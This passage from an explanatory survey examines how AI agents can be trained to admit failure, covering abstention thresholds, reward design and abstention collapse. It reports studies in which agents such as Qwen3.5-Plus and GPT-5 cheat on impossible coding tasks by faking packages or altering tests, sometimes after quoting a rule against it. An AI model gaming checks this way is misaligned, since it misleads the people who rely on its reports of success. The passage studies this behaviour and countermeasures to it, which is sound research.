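Giving the agent a way to stop helped more. Agents normally had up to ten submissions and received a report of the failed tests after each one. When Zhong and colleagues let them end the run immediately by flagging the task for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on the larger tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Shorter runs probably explain only a small part of the drop, since allowing several submissions instead of one had raised cheating by just five percentage points on average. Flagging a task also did not improve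 the agent's score. The option seems to have worked mainly by making it clear that stopping was acceptable.

Later models still cheat on such tasks. According to *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and on 20.0% when the prompt told it not to. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% and 37.5%, respectively. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, the same kind of prompt reduced Mythos Preview's cheating rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, while the rate for Opus 4.6 rose from 24.0% to 31.6%.

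Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, studied a more ordinary obstacle, a required package that agents could not obtain, for instance because it was on a company's private server. The agents had to set up a software project so that its tests would run, but the tests could pass only if the agent wrote a fake package or changed the tests. In an existing set-up system called SetupX, the model Qwen3.5-Plus did so in all 16 runs without a rule against it and in 15 of 24 runs with one. Some agents quoted the rule and then argued that a fake package was part of the set-up.

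To find out what would stop this, Matter built a simpler agent and tried several countermeasures. The table shows in how many of 16 runs the tests passed on an impossible project.

| Countermeasure | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 |
| Tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| Reporting tool and general policy against cheating | 16 | 5 |
| Same, with a policy that names fake packages | 2 | 0 |
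| Direct instruction to stop and explain, without faking packages | 3 | 0 |
| Direct instruction and reporting tool, with a report ending the run | 0 | 0 |

Neither model ever used the reporting tool when it was the only countermeasure. The agents could already report failure in their final message, so the tool gave them another way to stop but no reason to stop. The count of 16 cheating runs without countermeasures may overstate dishonesty, because nothing had forbidden a stand-in and a run counted as cheating even if the agent openly described the fake package in its report.

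The direct instruction shows that an agent can stop cheating without learning to quit. Qwen faked the package in only 3 of 16 runs, but in the other 13 it kept working until it reached the 60-step limit. When it also had the reporting tool and a report ended the run, it reported failure in 15 of 16 runs. The countermeasures did not make either model give up on a project it could set up, but Matter tested only one such project, and both models always succeeded at it.

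The same combination was less reliable in existing systems. In SetupX, which reads the model's actions from its written replies, it reduced faked set-ups from 15 to 7 out of 16. The number fell to zero once Matter turned every action, including reporting, into a native tool call (a request in the model's built-in format for using tools). In a second system, Repo2Run, 13 of 16 runs still ended with a fake package after that change. Repo2Run reminded the agent after every step to make the tests pass. Once Matter removed the reminder and replaced the original prompt with one that put less weight on passing tests, all 16 runs ended with a report that the set-up was impossible.

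## How much should an agent be paid for admitting that it cannot do a task?

Most of the training rewards described so far give an agent nothing for admitting failure. If an agent does get a reward for abstaining, the size of that reward determines how unsure the agent should be before it gives up.

### The abstention threshold

Suppose an agent has one chance to answer a question. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses λ, and abstaining earns 0. If the agent is right with probability p, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only if

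p > λ/(1 + λ).

The *abstention threshold* is the probability of success below which abstaining has a higher expected reward than attempting. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and abstaining earns r, the agent should answer only if its probability of success p is above r. For a single answer, this is equivalent to a scheme that gives 1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Adding λ to every reward in that scheme and dividing by 1 + λ turns the penalty for a wrong answer into a reward of r = λ/(1 + λ) for abstaining.

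| Penalty for a wrong answer | Equivalent payment for abstaining | Average reward for answering with an 80% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −1.0 |

The last column uses the penalty scheme, so with a penalty of 9 an agent that is 80% sure should abstain.

The rule comes from pattern recognition. C. K. Chow derived it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) for systems that may reject an input instead of classifying it. (This is not the Chow of Chow and Robbins.) Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold. If a well-calibrated system has a threshold of 0.75, raising it slightly rejects inputs that the system would have misclassified about a quarter of the time. Rejecting another 4% of inputs therefore removes about 1 percentage point of errors and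 3 points of right answers.

### Why right-or-wrong tests reward guessing

A test that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else sets the confidence threshold for answering at zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that abstaining is never the best response to such a test, whatever the model believes about the correct answer. Guessing a stranger's birthday earns the point about once in 365 tries, while saying "I don't know" never does. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined grade this way. Developers use benchmark scores to choose between models and training methods, so this grading can favor guessing even if nobody trains on the benchmarks directly.

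Kalai and colleagues propose adding penalties for mistakes to existing benchmarks and stating the rule in each question. For example, the model would read an instruction to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses 3 points. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model does best when it is large and a bold model does best when it is small. Stating the penalty allows a single model to adapt and do well in both cases.

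Their follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), tested the idea with four leading models on 4,326 factual questions. The researchers added a safeguard that has the model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered every model's score, including GPT-5's, which fell from 0.49 to 0.42. With a stated penalty of 1 for errors, it raised every model's score, and GPT-5's rose from 0.18 to 0.30.

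The safeguard also raised scores when the penalty applied but the question did not mention it, so the penalty alone was enough to reverse the incentive. Stating the penalty helped the models without the safeguard, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18. But with stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four of these models scored below zero and would have done better by always abstaining.

One objection is that models don't apply the threshold they are given. Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. With a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points.

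The models' poor knowledge of their own accuracy cannot fully explain this. In another test, Moon told the models the probability that their answer was right, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold.

Larger models often ignore penalties too. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models about penalties of up to 100, but the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also found that models answered almost every question, even when the penalty was high enough that they should have abstained often. The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more at higher thresholds, though not enough.

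The reply is that a test with stated penalties exposes this failure, which ordinary accuracy hides, and developers can then train models to respond to penalties. The evidence that such training works is mixed. Mohamadi and colleagues got good results by training a separate model for each penalty, but a single model given the penalty in its prompt responded only weakly. The approach is also limited in practice because users rarely state a threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge.

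### When the agent can try again

In the running example, an agent that has failed n times can abstain or make another attempt, which succeeds with probability 0.2 × q(n), where q(n) is its belief that the task is solvable. If abstaining pays r, success is worth only 1 − r more than quitting. Another attempt is therefore worth its cost c only if

0.2 × q(n) × (1 − r) > c.

With c = 0.05, the payment changes the stopping point as follows.

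| Payment for abstaining | Failures before quitting | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 47% |
| 0.2 | 6 | 44% |
| 0.3 | 5 | 40% |
| 0.4 | 4 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 22% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0% |

Whether the agent should stop after five failures depends on how much an admission of failure is worth to the user. If it lets the user hand the task to someone else, and that is worth 0.3 of a success, the agent should quit after five. If the admission is worth nothing to the user, the payment makes the agent quit too early. The loss is small, with the average reward, excluding the payment, falling from 0.216 to 0.203.

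The payment for admitting failure must also exceed what the agent would earn on average by falsely declaring success. Suppose the completion check passes 20% of false declarations. An agent that knows it has failed will then admit it only if r is above 0.2, and at that payment it quits after at most six failures. A developer can avoid this early quitting by penalizing declarations that fail the check and paying nothing for abstaining. With a penalty of λ, a false declaration earns 0.2 − 0.8λ on average, which is below zero if λ is above 0.25. The agent then makes seven attempts before admitting failure.

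When each attempt has a cost, the penalty and the payment are interchangeable only if that cost is divided by 1 + λ along with every other reward. With a payment of 0.5, the agent still stops after seven failures if each attempt costs 0.025, but it stops after two if each attempt costs 0.05.

If attempts carry no penalty, the inequality holds for any r below 1. The agent makes every permitted attempt before abstaining, because it can still collect the reward for abstaining at the end. With a limit of 30 attempts, the reward gets the agent to admit failure on every infeasible task, but not to stop before it has failed 30 times on each.

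### Quitting when the value drops below the payment

Davidov and colleagues check after every token whether the value of continuing, here the chance that the finished answer will be right, has dropped below the payment, and stop the model if it has. In their example, a model is working out half of 24, and its chance of success is 0.83 just before it writes an operator. A division sign raises the chance to 0.95, and a multiplication sign lowers it to 0.27. With a payment of 0.5, the model should quit only after the multiplication sign.

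If the values are exact, the rule not only does at least as well as never abstaining but also has these guarantees:

- It earns at least as much as deciding from the question alone.
- It earns at least as much as deciding at one fixed later point, provided that a value below the payment can't recover before that point.
- It is the best possible abstention rule if the model's answers are already the best possible. This is a demanding condition, because such a model would get every question right that has a right answer.

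The running example shows why the conditions matter when the reward for abstaining is 0.3, attempts are free and the limit is 30 attempts. After six failures, the chance of eventual success drops below 0.3, so an agent following the rule quits. Its average reward is 0.61, compared with 0.60 for never abstaining and 0.30 for abstaining at once. But an agent that abstains only after 30 failures averages 0.72. The rule misses this option because it compares quitting now only with never quitting, not with quitting later. Following the rule saves computing time compared with waiting, but the formal objective does not count that.

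The true values are unknown, so Davidov and colleagues estimate them. After letting the model finish many answers, they label every point in each answer by whether the final result was right. They then train a small network to predict the label from the model's internal activations at that point. The network adds only about 10,000 parameters to models with billions.

They tested the rule on two models, with school mathematics questions and much harder olympiad questions. The alternative methods determined whether to abstain either before the answer began or after a fixed number of tokens. Some used a similar small network, some prompted the model to say whether it could answer, and some fine-tuned it to abstain. The table shows accuracy on the 10% of olympiad questions that the model answered when it abstained on the rest.

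| Model | Without abstention | Best alternative | Value rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 16% | 34% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 43% | 75% | 91% |

To reach this accuracy, Phi-3 answers only a tenth of the questions, so its correct answers fall from 16% of all questions to about 6%. Such a strict threshold makes sense only if errors are very harmful. When the model abstained on 10% of questions, the rule saved 63% to 86% as many tokens as abstaining before the first token would have. When it abstained on 90%, the rule saved 92% to 95% as many.

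The researchers set the threshold to produce a chosen abstention rate, so accuracy depended only on whether the network ranked likely successes above likely failures. A developer who wants to match the reward for a handover to what it is actually worth also needs the network's estimates to be accurate as probabilities. Davidov and colleagues think the estimates could be improved in this respect.

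### Training with a fixed payment

The value rule leaves the model unchanged. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead built the reward for abstaining into training. They used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which sets the threshold for answering at a 50% chance of being right. For comparison, they trained the same model with −1 for anything except a right answer. The results below are averages over four sets of factual questions for Llama 3.1 8B, which received retrieved documents with each question.

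| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Abstaining scored as wrong | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Abstaining scored as 0 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Scoring abstention as 0 reduced wrong answers by 29 points and right answers by 8. Under the other reward, the model would have correctly answered about a fifth of the questions it gave up on. That is well below the threshold of one half, so it mostly abstained where it should.

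Wei and colleagues then varied the reward for abstaining. When a wrong answer earns −1 and abstaining earns r, the threshold is (1 + r)/2. On one of the question sets, the results were:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best, but their score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which counts an abstention as 0. If an abstention is worth 0.5, the model trained with 0.5 does best, averaging 0.52 against 0.49 for the one trained with 0. If an abstention is worth −0.5, the model trained with 0 still scores slightly higher than the one trained with −0.5 (0.25 against 0.23). So the right reward depends on the use, and training with a particular reward does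 not guarantee the best result even when abstentions are scored at that value.

A large penalty for wrong answers can make a model look too cautious when it is following its reward. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on difficult mathematics questions. With a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, it got 87.6% right and 6.25% wrong. With a penalty of 10, it got about 63% right and 2.75% wrong. For every 100 questions, that is about 25 fewer right answers and 3.5 fewer wrong ones. Under the larger penalty, this change raises the model's reward, because it loses about 25 points for right answers and avoids 35 points in penalties.

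### Where the payment stopped helping

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, tried a range of payments on two small models, Granite with 2 billion parameters and Qwen with 4 billion. A wrong answer always earned −1. On medical exam questions with four options, the models gave these results after training:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: right | Granite: wrong | Granite: abstained | Qwen: right | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: abstained |
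|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% | 6% | 78% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41% |

A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so at the first row's threshold of 25%, abstaining never has a higher expected reward than guessing, and neither model abstained. The threshold also explains why abstention rises down the table. Granite's 100% is a case of abstention collapse, which the next section examines.

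Training worked less well than the table suggests. Before training, Qwen with the option to abstain got 65.4% right and 27.3% wrong. Under the first three rewards, that untrained behavior would have earned an average of 0.09 to 0.13 more than the trained model did. Only the reward of 0.3 for abstaining produced an improvement, raising the average from 0.40 to 0.50. The test set had about 100 questions, so any one of these differences could be chance, but there is little sign that the smaller rewards for abstaining helped Qwen.

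The model's starting point mattered as much as the reward for abstaining. With that reward set to 0, Granite abstained on 78% of the medical questions when training began from the original model. The figure was 73% when Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned it on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know", but only 7% when they instead used "I don't know" as the answer to the questions it had got wrong.

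On open-ended mathematics, reinforcement learning alone did not teach Granite to abstain, because the original model almost never did so. It abstained on 0.03% of questions, so only about one in 400 groups of eight runs would contain an abstention for the reward to reinforce.

Fine-tuning the model on random "I don't know" answers before reward training taught it to abstain but lowered its average reward. With a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, it got 35% of questions right and 26% wrong, and abstained on the rest. The model that had never learned to abstain got 66% right and 34% wrong. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, the abstaining model averages about −0.1 per question and the other model 0.32.

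## Why do agents paid to abstain learn to give up at once?

Even a small reward for abstaining can lead to abstention collapse, in which the agent abstains on nearly everything, including tasks it can do. Zhang and colleagues produced a collapse with a reward of 0.05. They trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one earned 0, and the reply "not enough information" earned a fixed amount. Some agents went straight into reinforcement learning. Others first received supervised training on 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model.

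| Start | Reward for abstaining | Right | Abstained | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 49.3% | 1.7% | 50.0% |
| Original model | 0.05 | 0% | 99.9% | 0% |
| Original model | 0.10 | 0% | 99.9% | 0% |
| Original model | 0.20 | 0% | 92.1% | 0% |
| Supervised | 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Supervised | 0.20 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| Supervised | 0.40 | 46.9% | 33.8% | 70.8% |
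| Supervised | 0.60 | 43.8% | 42.1% | 75.0% |
| Supervised | 0.80 | 42.6% | 44.1% | 74.7% |

With a reward of 0.05 for abstaining, an agent should abstain only when its chance of being right is below 5%. Always abstaining earns 0.05 per question, while the agent trained without this reward would have earned about 0.49, so the collapse is a failure of learning. When agents began with supervised training, larger rewards for abstaining made them answer less often and more accurately. None of them collapsed, even with a reward of 0.80, where the agent averaged 0.78 on the test questions and would have earned 0.80 by abstaining on all of them.

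The same difference in starting point explains why unanswerable training questions had the contrasting effects described earlier. The agent that learned to refuse half of the test questions started from the original model. The agent that refused almost none had first gone through supervised training and almost never abstained before reinforcement learning, so there were few abstentions to reward.

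### Why abstaining wins early in training

Any language model can abstain in one short reply, while a right answer may take several good searches. An agent may therefore earn more by abstaining at first, even if it would earn more by trying once it was skilled. In the running example, suppose each attempt at a solvable task initially succeeds with probability 0.02 instead of 0.2. The first attempt then has a 0.012 chance of success and a penalty of 0.05, so the agent should quit at once. But if it always quits, it never gets the practice that would raise its success rate to 0.2 and its average reward to 0.216.

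This explanation fits a reward of 0.05 only if the untrained agent was right less than 5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues do not report its initial success rate, but it was probably above 5%. In *BAPO*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave the same model a prompt and a similar search tool. Without training, it correctly answered an average of 39% of questions across the three question sets that Zhang and colleagues used. Zhang and colleagues' stricter answer format may have lowered their agent's success rate, but something else probably contributed to the collapse.

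Dividing by the standard deviation in group-relative training could have taught the agents to give up at once. Zhang and colleagues used groups of 16 runs. Suppose that in each group 15 runs answer and one abstains for a reward of 0.05. Suppose also that half of the questions are hard, with a 5% chance of a right answer, and half are moderate, with a 50% chance.

| Question | Average reward for answering | Reward for abstaining | Average advantage of the abstaining run |
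|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.05 | 0.05 | +1.7 |
| Moderate | 0.50 | 0.05 | −0.9 |

Training can push an agent to abstain on the hard questions even though answering and abstaining earn the same there on average. In 46% of the groups for these questions, every answer is wrong, so the abstaining run is the only one with a reward above zero. Its advantage is then +3.87, the same as for a single right answer among 15 wrong ones, and it would be just as large if abstaining earned 0.001. An agent that does not yet distinguish the two kinds of question will learn to abstain on both, although abstaining earns no more on average than answering on either kind.

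Starting with supervised training reduces this effect. The agent already answered 53.0% of the test questions correctly before reinforcement learning, so fewer groups would have contained no correct answer.

Frequent abstention can be a reasonable response to the reward rather than a collapse. Liu and colleagues trained a smaller model with a fixed reward of 0.5 for "I don't know". It abstained on 53.1% of questions and got 30.6% right, compared with 45.1% for a model trained only to answer correctly. The abstaining model was mostly doing what the reward favored, though Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking. With 0.5 for each abstention and 1 for each correct answer, it averaged 0.57 per question and the other model averaged 0.45. The other model's 14.5-point lead in correct answers equals only about a quarter of the questions on which the abstaining model gave up, and answering those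 questions would have earned more than abstaining only if over half the answers were right.

### Why the agent does not recover

Once an agent abstains on most questions, it rarely learns that it could have answered them. Developers often try to prevent a drift like this with a *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from the original model. Zhang and colleagues had removed this penalty, but *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that keeping it may not have helped.

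They consider a reward of 1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The agent answers with probability p, and its answer is right with probability q. Training adjusts the log-odds of answering, v = ln(p/(1 − p)). The reward and the KL penalty together push v by

p(1 − p) × [(1 + λ)q − λ − β(v − v₀)],

where v₀ is the original model's log-odds and β is the strength of the KL penalty. The first part of the bracket, (1 + λ)q − λ, is the average reward for answering. The last part pulls the agent back toward its original behavior. The factor p(1 − p) multiplies both, and it shrinks toward zero as the agent stops answering.

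For example, suppose the model gets a question right 95% of the time, the original model answers 88% of the time, λ = 4.5 and β = 0.05.

| Probability of answering | Push toward answering from the reward | Pull back toward the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.025 |
| 0.01 | 0.0072 | 0.0033 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00007 | 0.00006 |

The reward's push shrinks because the agent can earn the reward for a right answer only by answering. The KL penalty's pull shrinks because the penalty averages over the current policy's actions, and a policy that almost always abstains rarely produces the answers it has dropped. In this example, abstaining on everything adds a total KL penalty of only 0.11. If the penalty instead averaged over the original model's actions, it would grow without limit as p approached zero and keep the agent answering some of the time.

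Both forces in the table still push toward answering, so training on this question alone would not cause a collapse. But a neural network uses the same parameters for all questions, so a change that makes the agent less likely to answer hard ones can also make it less likely to answer easy ones. Suppose 80% of questions have a 25% chance of a right answer and 20% have a 95% chance. With λ = 4.5, answering a hard question loses 3.125 on average and answering an easy one gains 0.725. Answering every question loses 2.36 per question on average, so training pushes a parameter that affects the chance of answering every question toward abstaining. The best policy would answer only the easy questions and earn 0.145 per question overall.

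In the models that Che and colleagues analyze, a collapse requires three conditions:

- Answering every question earns less on average than abstaining on every question.
- The decision to answer depends on shared parameters through a signal of limited range, such as a confidence between 0 and 1. If each question had its own parameter, the agent would learn the right choice for nearly all of them.
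- Abstention is an action that the agent can choose during training.

A developer who watches only the average reward may miss the collapse, because in this example the average rises from −2.36 toward 0 as the agent stops answering. Che and colleagues prove that, under further conditions, the remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time. The agent can eventually learn to separate easy questions from hard ones and begin answering again, but the limited range of the signal can delay this for a very long time.

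### When the size of the penalty stops mattering

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can also change the abstention threshold. Suppose seven of the eight runs in a group abstain and one answers. The answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 or 9. Training therefore encourages the answer if it is right more than half the time, whatever threshold the developer intended.

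With λ = 4.5, the threshold should be 82%. Once answers are so rare that a group seldom contains more than one, the threshold falls to 50%, so training encourages answers with a 50% to 82% chance of being right, even though these lose reward on average. Che and colleagues confirmed this by calculating every possible outcome for a group. They also trained a four-parameter decision rule on a real model's outputs and found that the penalty made no difference once answers were rare enough.

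The same calculation helps explain Zhang and colleagues' result. Their reward of 0.05 for abstaining should have set the threshold at 5%, but once nearly every run abstains, the threshold is again 50%. Training then discourages answers with a 5% to 50% chance of being right, even though they would earn more on average than abstaining. The untrained model was probably right more than 5% of the time, in which case the first of the three conditions did not hold. Dividing by the standard deviation may therefore have caused a collapse that the reward alone would not have.

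Discarding groups in which all runs score the same, as DAPO does, does not solve the problem. If the agent answers with probability 0.001, about 99.2% of groups of eight contain only abstentions. Replacing these groups makes each update stronger but takes about 125 times as many runs. The reward's average effect on the agent per run, counting discarded runs, stays the same.

### Abstaining on questions the model can answer

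Che and colleagues tested the theory by training all the parameters of Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions. They built a training set that met the first condition. On 80% of the questions, the model was right 15% to 35% of the time, and on the rest it was right at least 90% of the time. The penalty for a wrong answer was 4.5, so the model should have answered the easy questions and abstained on the hard ones. It had to choose between answering and abstaining with its first token, so the researchers could measure the exact probability of answering. Training did not divide by the standard deviation, so that step could not have caused a collapse.

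The researchers tested the model on 500 easy questions held out of training. The median probability of answering started at 1.000, fell to 0.008 or less within ten updates in all three training runs, and was below 0.00002 by update 8,000. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was right 94% to 97% of the time throughout training, so it had not lost the ability to answer correctly.

In a control, Che and colleagues removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, leaving the KL penalty on them in place. The median stayed at 1.000 in all three runs. This is strong evidence that the bad prospects on hard questions caused the model to abstain on easy ones. At the end of training, the reward's push on the collapsed models was zero and the KL penalty's pull was nearly zero, as the theory predicts.

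A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten updates, although the original model already abstained on about half of the questions it could answer. Its probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 updates, then recovered between updates 6,310 and 7,943. The median ended at 1.0 but the mean was only 0.65, so the model still abstained on many easy questions. A developer who stopped after 5,000 updates would have seen no sign of the coming recovery.

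The experiment shows that a collapse can happen without any loss of ability, but not how common it is. The researchers chose the mixture and a severe penalty, and the models made their decision before doing any work. A search agent that can abstain after reading several pages has more information, which may help it separate easy questions from hard ones. Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training and having the model state its confidence instead, which the next section discusses.

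### Rewards that depend on the question

Other researchers keep abstention as an action but change what it earns. Zhang and colleagues make abstaining worth less on questions that the agent can probably answer. Before training it to abstain, they estimate its chance p of answering each question correctly. The basic reward for abstaining is

1 − p^γ,

where γ, the "courage" factor, is between 0 and 1. Any p below 0.05 counts as 0.05.

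When p = 0.3, the agent can expect a reward of 0.30 from answering a question. With γ = 1, abstaining earns 0.70, so the agent should abstain. With γ = 0.2, p^γ is 0.79 and abstaining earns only 0.21, so the agent should answer. A smaller γ therefore lowers the chance of success at which answering becomes worthwhile. The second column of the table gives that chance for the basic reward.

| γ | Answering earns more if p is above | Original model: right | Original model: abstained | Supervised start: right | Supervised start: abstained |
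|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 32.2% | 36.0% | 45.8% | 38.3% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 38.1% | 39.5% | 48.4% | 30.6% |
| 0.25 | 28% | 44.1% | 26.9% | 50.9% | 22.5% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 45.9% | 24.6% | 52.9% | 19.2% |
| 0.125 | 19% | 48.7% | 10.4% | 54.5% | 12.5% |
| 0 | 0% | 49.3% | 1.7% | 55.2% | 1.2% |

None of these agents collapsed, even when training began from the original model. But linking the reward to ability probably didn't prevent collapse. With γ = 1, abstaining on a question with p = 0.05 earns a basic reward of 0.95, which is 19 times the fixed reward that caused a collapse.

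A second part of the method is a more likely explanation. The algorithm calculates how often the agent should abstain by averaging 1 − p^γ over each batch of questions. If the agent abstains more often than that, the reward for abstaining falls, reaching −1 if the agent abstains on everything. If all questions were like the one above, with γ = 0.2, the calculated rate would be 21%. An agent that abstained 60% of the time would then earn −0.38 for abstaining, less than for a wrong answer. This correction has to act early, because a group in which all runs abstain produces no update. Zhang and colleagues did not test the two parts separately.

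After a supervised start, the adaptive reward did only slightly better than a fixed one. With γ = 0.25, the agent abstained on 22.5% of questions and got 50.9% right, compared with 23.9% and 48.8% for a fixed reward of 0.20. The adaptive reward also takes extra computing time because developers must estimate p for every training question.

Liu and colleagues give a reward of 0.5 for abstaining only when no run in the group finds the right answer. Abstaining can still reinforce itself, because it is rewarded more often when other runs abstain too. Suppose each of eight runs has a 30% chance of success if it answers. If the other seven all answer, they all fail only 8% of the time, so abstaining earns about 0.04 on average, while answering earns 0.30. If the other seven all abstain, abstaining earns 0.5 and answering still earns 0.30.

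Their solution is to delay most of the reward for abstaining until the agent's accuracy stops improving, so the agent has time to become skilled before it can gain much by abstaining. Until then, they reward abstention only if the agent abstains less than 5% of the time. Later, they also withhold the reward on questions where the runs give many different answers, to keep the agent exploring. With both safeguards, the small model abstained on 16.8% of questions and got 44.8% right, almost as many as the model trained only on correctness. Without them, it abstained on 35.2% and got 37.8% right.

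### Adjusting the advantage instead

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, estimate the chance of success during training from the group itself. Here p is the share of right answers among the runs that answered. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so abstaining avoids an expected loss of 1 − p and forgoes an expected gain of p. They therefore set its reward at

(1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p.

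With this reward, the agent should abstain in the same cases as with a fixed reward of 0. Answering earns 2p − 1 on average, so under both rewards abstaining earns more whenever p is below one half. The new reward only doubles the difference in average reward between answering and abstaining.

Using the abstention reward directly in group-relative training also weakens the signal from rare right answers. Suppose that in a group of eight runs, one is right, three are wrong and four abstain. Then p = 0.25 and abstaining earns 1 − 2p = 0.5, which raises the group's mean and standard deviation and so shrinks the right run's advantage. TIAR avoids this by calculating advantages with a reward of 0 for abstaining, then adding 1 − 2p to the advantage of each abstaining run.

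| Run | Advantage with fixed reward of 0 | Advantage with reward of 1 − 2p | Advantage with TIAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +1.89 | +1.26 | +1.89 |
| Abstained | +0.38 | +0.63 | +0.88 |
| Wrong | −1.13 | −1.26 | −1.13 |

TIAR's measured benefit is slight. Pan and colleagues scored how well a model chose which questions to abstain on in 31 datasets. TIAR beat the fixed reward on 17 of them, and average accuracy was nearly the same (72.6% against 72.7%). Each result comes from one training run of 20 updates, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

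TIAR also does little to prevent a collapse. If no run in a group is right, p is 0 and TIAR adds 1 to the advantage of abstaining, which strengthens the push to abstain while the agent is still unskilled. If every run abstains, p is undefined and TIAR changes nothing.

### Why TruthRL did not collapse

In TruthRL, Wei and colleagues used a fixed reward of 0 for abstaining and a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, and their models kept answering. Che and colleagues give two reasons why this is compatible with their theory. First, the intended threshold was already 50%, so dividing by the standard deviation could not have moved it there. Second, answering every question may not have lost reward on average.

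Wei and colleagues' results support the second reason in the tests where the model received retrieved documents. On CRAG, the question set used for training, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained only to be correct got 60.3% right and almost all the rest wrong. Answering every question was therefore worth an average of about 0.2 per question, more than the 0 for abstaining.

Without documents, that reason does not apply. The version trained only to be correct got 42.8% of questions right and 57.2% wrong, so answering everything lost reward on average. The version trained with TruthRL got 38.7% of all questions right and 16.3% wrong, so it still answered 55% of them. Losing reward by answering everything is therefore not enough to cause a collapse if the model can learn which questions to answer. During training, abstentions became more common in groups without a right answer and less common in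 groups with one, which suggests that the model was learning which questions to answer.

Granite, the small model that abstained on every medical question in the previous section, faced worse odds. When it never abstained, it answered about 49% of the questions correctly, so with a penalty of 1 for errors, answering every question earned about −0.02 on average. Abstaining earned 0.3. Abstaining on every question was therefore the best the model could do unless it could identify a group of questions that it answered correctly more than 65% of the time.

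When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that judged TruthRL's answers with a simple rule-based check, the trained model got almost no questions right, got 3.6% wrong, and abstained on the rest. The researchers attribute this to the rule's poorer training signal. A rule that rejects right answers because of their wording would have this effect. If a model is right 60% of the time but the check accepts only half of its right answers, it is rewarded for answering only 30% of the time. If answering is worthwhile only when the chance of reward is above 50%, the model should abstain, even though most of its answers are right.

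## Can an agent be trained to state its chance of success and stop by a threshold?

Abstention collapse can happen only if the agent can abstain during training, so Che and colleagues propose removing that option. The agent must attempt every training task and state the probability that its attempt is right. The developer applies a threshold only once the agent is in use, for example by withholding every answer with a stated probability below 75%. The agent keeps practicing on tasks it will later decline, and one trained agent can serve users who need different levels of certainty.

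This also avoids relying on models to follow a penalty stated in the prompt, which they do poorly. As Moon notes, *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* found that models scored higher when the researchers applied the threshold afterward to the models' stated confidence.

### Why an honest report earns the most

A *proper scoring rule* scores stated probabilities so that an agent gets the best average score by reporting the true probability. The best-known example is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It penalizes a stated probability c by (c − Y)², where Y is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails.

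Suppose an agent has a 0.3 chance of being right.

| Report | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.30 |
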